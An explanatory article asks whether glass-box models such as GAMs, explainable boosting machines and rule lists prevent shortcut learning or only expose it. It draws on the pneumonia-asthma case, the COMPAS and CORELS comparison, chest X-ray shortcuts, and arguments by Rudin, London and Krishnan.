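# Whether inherently interpretable models prevent shortcut learning or only expose it

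## What are glass-box models, and what would it mean for one to prevent a shortcut?

A glass-box model, also called an inherently interpretable model, is a predictive model whose whole calculation a person can read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of simple curves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines the opposite, a black box, as a function that is either too complicated for any human to follow or proprietary. Some researchers, including Rudin, want glass-box models to replace black boxes wherever errors can do serious harm, as in medicine and criminal justice. Part of the appeal is that someone who can read a model might notice when it gets the right answer for a bad reason, as machine-learning models often do. Critics reply that a readable model picks up the same misleading patterns as an unreadable one trained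 on the same data, and that a person can see a pattern without knowing that it misleads.

### Shortcuts and confounded effects

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails or does harm in the model's intended use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes, so a test set with the same layout could not show which one the network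 had learned. Geirhos and colleagues say the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", since nothing in the training data marked position as the wrong answer.

Defining a shortcut as a rule that fails on data that differ systematically from the training data is too narrow for medicine, because a pattern can keep predicting accurately and still hurt people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have gained most now die sooner, and the model separates long from short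 survivors at least as well as before. The paper proves that some models behave this way even in a very simple setting, with one yes/no feature and one yes/no treatment.

In a confounded effect, a third factor, such as the treatment patients received, produces some or all of the association between a feature and the outcome. This is not the same as a shortcut. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range and night-time brightness vary together because the phase of the moon drives both. Lighting the beach with a lamp would not change the tide, but someone could still predict the tide fairly well by measuring the brightness.

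Whether a confounded effect is harmless depends on what the prediction is for. Take QRISK3, a model of a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, which van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, use as an example. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins and ignored any statins they began later. The model therefore estimates

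$$P(T \le t \mid X),$$

the probability that the event time $T$ falls within the horizon $t$ for someone with features $X$, given the prescribing habits of the time. That is a sensible number for forecasting how many heart attacks a population will have, as long as those habits last. A doctor who is deciding whether to prescribe needs a different number,

$$P(T^{v=\infty} \le t \mid X),$$

where $v$ is the time at which treatment starts and $v=\infty$ means that it never does. If statins work, the first number is lower than the second, and a doctor who mistakes one for the other will undertreat. The mistake is easy to make: Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, point out that offering treatment to people with high scores already assumes the score is the risk without treatment. The best-known case in this field, in which models learned that asthma lowers the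 risk of dying from pneumonia, turns on the same confusion.

Machine-learning researchers disagree about what makes a correlation bad. Bell and Wang found four reasons in the papers they surveyed: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it is socially or ethically harmful. The definition of a shortcut above uses only failure to generalise and harm, so a pattern that no doctor would think of is not a shortcut if it holds up in use. People therefore cannot tell from the training table alone whether a pattern is a shortcut. They also need domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the data arose and how the model will be used.

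### Models that add up curves

Risk models usually add their terms on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of about −2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%. So a term of a given size always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but how much it changes the probability depends on the patient's risk before it is added.

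A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome (for a yes/no outcome, the probability of a yes), $g$ converts it to the scale on which the terms are added (usually log-odds for a yes/no outcome), and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that shows what one feature $x_j$ adds to the prediction. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

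Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this family to the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict death. Its age curve is about −0.27 up to the age of 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For a patient who starts from a 10% risk and is average in everything else, those values give risks of about 8% and 14%. The method also shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Someone repairing the model can then delete a curve without biasing the predictions as a whole.

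Plain GAMs miss effects that depend on two features at once, so many versions add pairwise terms:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A person can read each pairwise term as a heat map. The pneumonia data have 46 features, so there are 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues fitted the single curves first, ranked the pairs by how well they accounted for the remaining error, and kept ten.

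The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular modern GAM, which *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released as open-source software. Fitting starts with a flat curve for every feature. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the current model's errors using the first feature alone, shrinks the tree's output by a low learning rate and adds the result to that feature's curve. It then recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features repeatedly. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01. The trees are typically one or two splits deep and work on a fixed grid of at most a few hundred bins per feature, according to *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). After fitting, all the trees for a feature are combined into a lookup table,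 which is that feature's shape function.

The cycling matters when one feature is a proxy for another, meaning the two are correlated and carry much of the same information. If the first feature took all its steps at once, it would absorb everything they share. Taking small steps in turn spreads the shared signal over both curves. But the fitting procedure responds only to the remaining errors, so a feature that reduces them gets a curve regardless of why it does so.

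### Rule lists

A rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The complete list predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and no for everybody else.

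Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

$$R = \ell + \lambda K,$$

where $\ell$ is the fraction of training cases the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Suppose three rules misclassify 34.0% of cases and a fourth would bring that down to 33.4%. The shorter list scores 0.370 and the longer one 0.374, so the fourth rule goes. The same price also caps the length: an empty list is wrong at most half the time, so no optimal list can have more than 50 rules.

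CORELS supplies a certificate that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower $R$. The guarantee is strong but narrow, because $R$ counts only training errors and list length. A shortcut that cuts training error by two points therefore beats a valid rule that cuts it by one and a half. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are only predictive and that nobody should make policy from them, in part because they are not causal models.

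### Reading a model versus explaining one

A post hoc explanation is a separate account of a black box's predictions, made after training. Two common post hoc tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Rudin argues that such an account can never match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

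A glass-box model doesn't need a separate explanation that could disagree with it. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, count a model as a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. A glass-box model can therefore be used to check explanation methods. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, graded SHAP and LIME against the feature importances of an EBM, which they could calculate exactly.

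This shows the reader exactly how the model calculates its prediction, but not necessarily how the world works. Caruana and colleagues caution that adding or dropping a feature and retraining the model would also change the curves of the remaining features correlated with it. The age curve therefore describes how one model uses age, given the other 45 features it was trained on.

### Preventing, exposing and repairing

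Preventing a shortcut means keeping the model from learning it. Exposing one means making a learned shortcut visible to the people who check the model, and repairing one means removing or correcting it. Arguments for glass-box models often run these together. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) claim that interpretable models are easier to troubleshoot, and a model needs troubleshooting only if something has gone wrong in it. A reader could easily mistake this for a claim about prevention, because they also complain that black boxes often predict the right answer for the wrong reason. Caruana and colleagues likewise wrote that their model allowed people to recognise and remove bad patterns that it had already learned.

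Testing whether a glass box prevents a shortcut requires training it and a black box on the same data, with a known shortcut included, and checking whether the glass box relies on the shortcut less. Bin Tareaf and colleagues come close to this. They trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. Two of the 39 features, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, tend to follow from heart disease being found, so they are of little help in screening people with undiagnosed disease. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. When the two features were removed, the AUROC of the EBM, a glass box, fell from 0.893 to 0.843. CatBoost, a black box made of boosted trees, fell from 0.893 to 0.844, and all ten models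 lost between 0.049 and 0.051. This suggests that the glass box relied on the two features as much as the other models did. The study used one dataset with two very strong features, so it leaves open whether a simpler model might ignore a weaker shortcut.

A model's design can prevent a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type built for images, could not have taken the position shortcut in the stars-and-moons task. But a convolutional network is no easier to read than the network that failed. Evidence that glass-box models prevent shortcuts therefore has to show that readability, or the constraints that come with it, blocked the shortcut.

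To expose a shortcut, a model has to display it in a form that matches what is going on, and a person has to recognise the problem. Either step can fail. Proxies can split one strong effect into several weak-looking curves, and a suppressor variable, which doesn't predict the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, can get a large term of its own. (If a thermometer reads too high in a warm room, room temperature will help a model detect fever, though warm rooms don't cause fever.) Good evidence would come from reviewers who find a shortcut that nobody has told them about, and who find it more often with the glass box than with a black box and the usual diagnostic tools. Anecdotes rarely include that comparison. The developers of one neural network reported that it used the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which is a clue to the equipment and not to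 the patient's lungs. Rudin says this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, but it was noticed with the black box too. In the heart attack study, the researchers sorted the features by leakage risk before they fitted any model, because they knew what a chest CT scan is for, so the curves played no part in the discovery.

A repair succeeds if the edited model does better in its intended use. A more sensible-looking curve is not enough, since proxies may reproduce the effect of a deleted term. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found this when they tried to reduce a difference between the sexes, which is a fairness problem and not strictly a shortcut, though the mechanics are the same. At their screening threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks and 75.4% of women's. Deleting every term that involved sex cut the average gap only from 0.128 to 0.043. When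 they also adjusted the baseline for each sex, the gap fell to 0.010. But repairability favours glass-box models only if the edit achieves something that people cannot achieve with a black box. Here it did not, since XGBoost, another boosted-tree model but with no curves to edit, reached 0.011 with a separate threshold for each sex.

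## Why did models of pneumonia patients learn that asthma lowers the risk of death?

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to predict which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home. The disease caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997). The group wanted to find as many low-risk patients as possible while making very few fatal mistakes. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues put the acceptable death rate among patients classified as low-risk at about 1% in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995).

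Cooper and colleagues' main dataset held the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals, and about 11% of the patients died. Because the records didn't cover people who had stayed at home, the researchers had to assume that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They stated this assumption explicitly and explained that the ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home at random, which would be unethical. The assumption turned out to be wrong for patients with asthma.

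### What the neural networks gained

Caruana and colleagues, who described the project twenty years later, compare the models by AUC, the measure called AUROC in the heart attack study. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a high AUC is no evidence that the ranking would hold if the care changed.

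On one dataset the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the group gave up less accuracy than this gap suggests when it later turned the networks down. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a second, smaller dataset of 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. Its models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training cases but 0.829 when trained on only 800 of them, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that their method of selecting variables caused the drop. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the best network's 0.863.

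On the main dataset, the networks outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on those patients by a different measure, the share of predicted survivors who died, and found all eight within one percentage point of each other.

### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. A typical rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. On one of the datasets, the method also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

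Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals would have admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia straight away, some directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Asthmatics also watch their breathing, so they probably sought help sooner.

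This explanation is very plausible, but it is the doctors' judgement, not a measurement. None of the papers on the project gives the share of asthmatics who went to intensive care, or their death rate. Asthmatics sent home would lose any benefit of intensive care but might keep some of the benefit of coming in early. The data could also contain a third effect. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia and sent other mild cases home, the asthmatics in an inpatient database would be less ill to begin with. All three effects would lower the asthma term, and a reader cannot tell from the term alone how much each contributed.

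The group decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatics, but Caruana and colleagues write that the group worried about patterns nobody had found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia and recommended sending them home.

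But logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers could see the negative weight and change it, which supports the claim that glass-box models help people find and repair shortcuts. The study is evidence against the claim that these models prevent shortcuts, since both of the readable methods that Caruana and colleagues describe learned this one.

A readable rule based on the same 14,199 inpatients did come into medical use. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997, *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*) sorted patients into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days and tested the rule on 38,039 other inpatients. That was a much bigger test than most clinical models get, but testing on more inpatients can't show that a pattern comes from how hospitals treat them.

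### Had the neural network learned it too?

Nobody seems to have checked whether the neural network learned the pattern. The reasoning was that if the rule learner had found it, the more accurate network must have found it too. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the network "certainly" had. In a talk two years later, Caruana was "pretty sure" it had, and the slides of another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), use the word "probably".

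The two papers by Cooper's group don't establish whether the neural network learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The 1997 paper mentions asthma only in lists of variables. The network received all 46 features, so it could have used asthma, but Cooper and colleagues note that it is hard to tell what a trained network has learned by inspecting it. In the 2005 study, asthma was again one of the network's inputs, but neither the 35 rules nor the logistic regression used it. The paper reports no test of how asthma affected the network's predictions.

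Someone could easily have tested the network by switching the asthma entry in each patient's record from "no" to "yes" and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Even without that test, the inference that the network linked asthma to lower risk is a good one, because asthma was available to it and using it would have reduced the training error. The size of the effect remains unknown. Anyone who already suspects a problem with asthma can run the same test on a black box, but in this case the readable rule gave the group a reason to suspect it.

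The 2005 study shows how an evaluation could miss an error of this kind. Of 686 test patients, the network would have sent 394 home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had one. The network looks cheaper and slightly safer. However, 132 of its 394 home patients had actually been in hospital, and the calculation assumes their outcomes would have been the same at home. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption and call their results preliminary. If the network had wrongly rated some patients as low-risk because hospital care had saved them, the evaluation would have counted those patients as successes.

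### The same records twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the 46 features of the 14,199 inpatients with newer methods, including the GAM with pairwise terms whose age curve appeared in the previous section. They tested the models on 4,352 patients they had kept out of training.

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | No | 0.846 |
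| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.849 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | Yes | 0.858 |

The readable GAMs performed best, though the differences were small. Part of their lead over logistic regression came from how they handle continuous measurements. Logistic regression used ranges defined by medical experts, such as ages 69 to 72, and when the researchers gave the GAM with pairwise terms those same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01. According to Caruana, the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

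It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, as had the rule learner and logistic regression. All three models were readable, and even the most accurate one learned the shortcut.

The new model also had negative terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns the researchers had missed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since people with these conditions may get care earlier and more aggressively, and they proposed removing or editing the terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He explains that nobody had noticed these patterns because the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading one glass-box model therefore doesn't reveal everything another model could learn from the same records. The 1990s group could have deleted the asthma rule, found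 nothing else alarming among the rules, and still been wrong to trust the network.

There is less evidence for these newer suspicions than for the asthma explanation. In 2017 Caruana still wrote that "we assume" they have the same explanation, and he reports no comparison of how doctors treated these patients. The negative term for chest pain could have a cause other than treatment. For example, chest pain might bring people to hospital with a milder illness.

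The model's curve for heart rate was almost flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When Caruana and colleagues looked into this, they found that no patient had a recorded value in that range and that the database held a zero for 91% of patients. They call this a surprising aspect of the data, which the unusual curve led them to discover. But a note under a table in the 1997 paper, published 18 years earlier, had already explained that the database recorded a zero both for values in the normal range and for values missing from the patient's notes.

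Caruana and colleagues warn that people may read the models causally because they are easy to understand, although the models rest on correlation. For example, risk rises suddenly at about age 67, perhaps because people retire and their insurance changes, and again at about 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently. The jumps might also come from overfitting, other features in the model, or something that nobody measured. The asthma effect comes from something the models' data left out. The 46 features describe the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, but not the treatment that followed.

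### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up, since the papers don't give death rates for asthmatics. Suppose every asthmatic with pneumonia gets intensive care and 6% die, while all other pneumonia patients get ordinary care and 11% die. Suppose also that 30% of the asthmatics would die with ordinary care.

A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature has two numbers to fit, a baseline and a weight, so it can match both observed death rates exactly. The baseline is the log-odds of an 11% risk, about −2.09. The weight is the difference between the two groups:

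$$\ln\frac{0.06}{0.94} - \ln\frac{0.11}{0.89} \approx -2.75 + 2.09 = -0.66.$$

Asthma roughly halves the odds of death in this model. A GAM would show the same gap centred on zero. If one patient in ten had asthma, the term would be about −0.59 for asthmatics and +0.07 for the rest. A rule learner would produce a rule linking asthma to lower risk. A well-fitted neural network would also predict 6% for asthmatics and 11% for the rest, because those are the death rates in the records.

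The weight that describes asthmatics in ordinary care has the opposite sign:

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.11}{0.89} \approx -0.85 + 2.09 = +1.24.$$

This would multiply the odds of death by about three and a half. No training method could calculate that figure from the table, because the table contains no asthmatics who received ordinary care.

If the hospital then uses the fitted model to ration intensive care, giving it only to patients with a predicted risk above 8%, the asthmatics won't receive it, because their predicted risk is 6%. Out of every 1,000 asthmatics, 300 will die instead of 60.

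The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. If one patient in ten has asthma, the model with the weight of −0.66 has an AUC of 0.524 on new patients treated in the old way. That is poor, as expected from a single feature, but better than guessing. A model with the weight of +1.24, which is the one the hospital needs, scores 0.476, which is worse than guessing. Caruana makes the same point about the real pneumonia data in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, where he says that a model gets high accuracy on the test set by predicting patterns like this one.

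### Right for an insurer, wrong for an admissions desk

Whether the asthma term of −0.66 is a problem depends on how the model is used. Caruana compares two users of the pneumonia model. An insurance company wants to predict how many of its customers will die, so that it can set prices and put aside enough money to care for the survivors. Asthmatics do die less often under the care they get, so a model that takes this into account will make the company's forecasts more accurate. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to a patient without that care, which makes the same term dangerous for this use.

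In the invented example, an insurer with 1,000 asthmatic pneumonia patients should expect 60 deaths. Changing the model's asthma term from negative to +1.24 would repair the model for the other user, but an insurer given that version would expect 300 deaths and get its reserves badly wrong.

The asthma term is a confounded effect in both cases, because treatment produces it. It is a shortcut only when the model is used to decide admissions, where it does harm. The two users could have identical copies of the model, so an expert who read every term would still have to ask what the model was for to tell whether the asthma term is a shortcut. Caruana similarly concludes that neither the data nor the models are inherently right or wrong, and takes this as a reason to want models that people can read. Reading the model lets someone ask whether the asthma term suits the purpose, but in this case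 the answer came from doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

The insurer's forecast also depends on that treatment staying the same. If hospitals followed the unedited model and stopped giving asthmatics intensive care, their death rate would rise towards 30%, and the model would be wrong for the insurer too.

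## Why do some researchers want glass-box models to replace black boxes?

The Pittsburgh group rejected its neural networks for a single decision about one disease. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should make the same choice wherever a bad prediction can do serious harm. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, probably the best-known case for glass-box models, Rudin mainly criticizes a common compromise in which developers train a black box and then add a second model to explain it.

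### Rudin's argument

Rudin starts with accuracy, the main reason people defend black boxes. She calls it a myth that people necessarily lose accuracy by choosing a model they can read. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of past strokes, rather than raw pixels or sound. She writes that once such data is properly prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

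Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made significant gains by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and reprocessing the data. The most accurate models it found were sparse, with few terms.

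Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate glass-box models in many fields. A finite dataset often fits many models about equally well, and researchers call this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. Finding that model may still take a lot of computation. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) also notes that equally accurate GAMs can show quite different patterns.

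The next premise is that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that race mattered in the approximation even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could attribute to race what COMPAS calculates from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. COMPAS may still be biased, but an approximation can reproduce a model's outputs fairly well while using different features.

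Rudin argues that glass-box models are easier to troubleshoot and to combine with outside information. When someone suspects a fault in an explained black box, they have to check both the black box and the model that explains it, since either could be wrong. Outside information is a problem with COMPAS, a recidivism score that doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. They could see the omission if they could read the model.

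Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The aim is partly to change incentives, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but has little to sell if the model is three lines long. Rudin admits that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

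### Three rules against COMPAS

The three-line model is the one that CORELS learned from the Broward County records:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

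COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet on the Broward County data the two models have similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives. The extra questions also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of each other, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

For a model with three inputs it is about 3%. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided bail outcomes.

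This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it has little to do with shortcuts. COMPAS is a score designed by experts, not a machine-learning model, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret and laborious score was no more accurate than a public and simple one in one county. It doesn't show whether a complicated learned model would have relied on worse patterns than the rule list does.

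The rule list may also rely on a shortcut, because it predicts arrests, which depend on the police as well as the person. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 people released into each of two neighbourhoods commit one new offence within two years. Police make an arrest for three in four offences in the first neighbourhood and one in four in the second. The records will show 30 arrests per 100 people released in the first and 10 in the second, although people in both offend equally often.

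The list doesn't use addresses, but it does count prior offences. If the same arrest rates applied in the past, someone who has committed eight offences will have about six on record in the first neighbourhood and two in the second, and will meet the condition of more than three priors only in the first. The rule would mislead a judge who wants to know how dangerous someone is, though a jail would be right to use it to plan its number of beds.

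A reader can see from the list that it predicts arrest and which features it uses. The reader might then ask how policing affects who is arrested, but answering that requires information from outside the list. The question is also easy to miss. Rudin's paper carefully defines the outcome as arrest, but an appendix describes using age and criminal history "to predict future crime". The matching error rates don't help a reader notice the question either, because both models were predicting the same arrests.

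### What the argument implies about shortcuts

Only Rudin's premise about troubleshooting is directly about finding bad patterns. The accuracy premise is about whether switching to a glass box makes predictions less accurate. The faithfulness premise supports the claim that glass boxes expose shortcuts, because a shortcut that someone reads in a glass-box model is part of the model's calculation. None of these premises is a reason to think that a glass box learns fewer shortcuts.

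Another defence of black boxes is that they find hidden patterns in data. Rudin replies that if a pattern is useful enough for a black box to exploit, "an interpretable model might also locate the same pattern and use it". She means this as a point in favour of interpretable models, but it applies equally to shortcuts such as the asthma pattern, which every readable model of the pneumonia data described by Caruana and colleagues picked up.

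She also concedes that bad patterns are common: "the plague of confounding haunts a vast number of datasets, and particularly medical datasets". She says that building a good glass box takes more than data: "Domain expertise is needed to construct the definition of interpretability for the domain", as well as the features. Rudin and colleagues later added that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust, because reading one may give people good reason to distrust it.

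The proposed rule compares models by performance, which a model can improve by using a shortcut. Rudin doesn't discuss this problem. In the invented pneumonia example, the asthma term that a hospital needs did worse than the dangerous one on patients treated in the old way. A regulator who relied on that test would conclude that the repaired glass box was less accurate, so the company could keep its black box. The rule would work properly only if the regulator measured performance in the intended use, which is much harder.

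### How researchers noticed the word "portable"

Rudin's most specific claim about shortcuts concerns chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and also tested them on the Indiana images. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could do well just by identifying an image's source. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

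To test this explanation, the team varied the pneumonia rate for each hospital in the training data. When both rates were 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, and the researchers got it without reading the network's calculation.

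At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error in 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a note that the scanner was portable. Zech and colleagues write that these features "only became apparent to us after manual image review".

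The other way was a post hoc explanation. Zech's blog post about the study, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, describes heatmaps of the regions that pushed a network trained on NIH images towards a diagnosis. In one image of an enlarged heart, the heatmap highlighted both the heart and the word "PORTABLE". In a pneumonia case, the visible sign of disease in the lung lowered the network's prediction of pneumonia, but the prediction was still fairly good because of the label and the edges of the image.

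Rudin's full claim is that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with "an interpretable model, or even an explainable model". Researchers found it in roughly the second way, by using heatmaps to explain a black box, so the case can't show that people need a glass box to find such a shortcut. It is also weak support for relying on heatmaps, because one success doesn't show how often they miss a shortcut. To measure that, researchers have to plant shortcuts on purpose.

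A glass box also might not have shown the whole problem. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. If such a network had picked out the word "PORTABLE" for comparison, a reader would have spotted it at once. But in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each picture were each enough on their own for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in image processing or compression may be responsible. A reader shown a patch of lung would probably not notice such differences.

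### Two philosophers who disagree

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that doctors should judge a tool by whether careful tests show that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate black box in favour of a readable model may be harming patients.

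This is a serious objection. A good trial, unlike someone reading the model, can reveal harm from a pattern that nobody has recognised. If a trial had used the pneumonia model to decide admissions, it could have revealed the extra deaths among asthmatics even if nobody understood the cause.

Most validation is much weaker than that. The pneumonia networks did well on held-out patients because those patients had received the same care as the training patients. Testing at another hospital is better, but Zech and colleagues point out that some shortcuts will work there too. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for people too ill to leave their beds, so a network that associates portable X-rays with pneumonia may be accurate at every hospital while adding little to what the doctor already knows. Rudin and colleagues add that performance figures can mislead even without a shortcut. They cite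 a fertility-treatment model whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases.

London's standard therefore requires testing a model in its intended use, which is sometimes unethical. For example, Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to send pneumonia patients home at random. Someone also has to decide whether a model is safe enough to try on patients, and reading the model is an easy way to catch some of the worst mistakes. Reading is a poor substitute for a trial, because readers catch only the mistakes they know enough to question.

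Maya Krishnan makes a more general objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If so, they should pursue those goals directly and treat interpretability as only one possible way to reach them.

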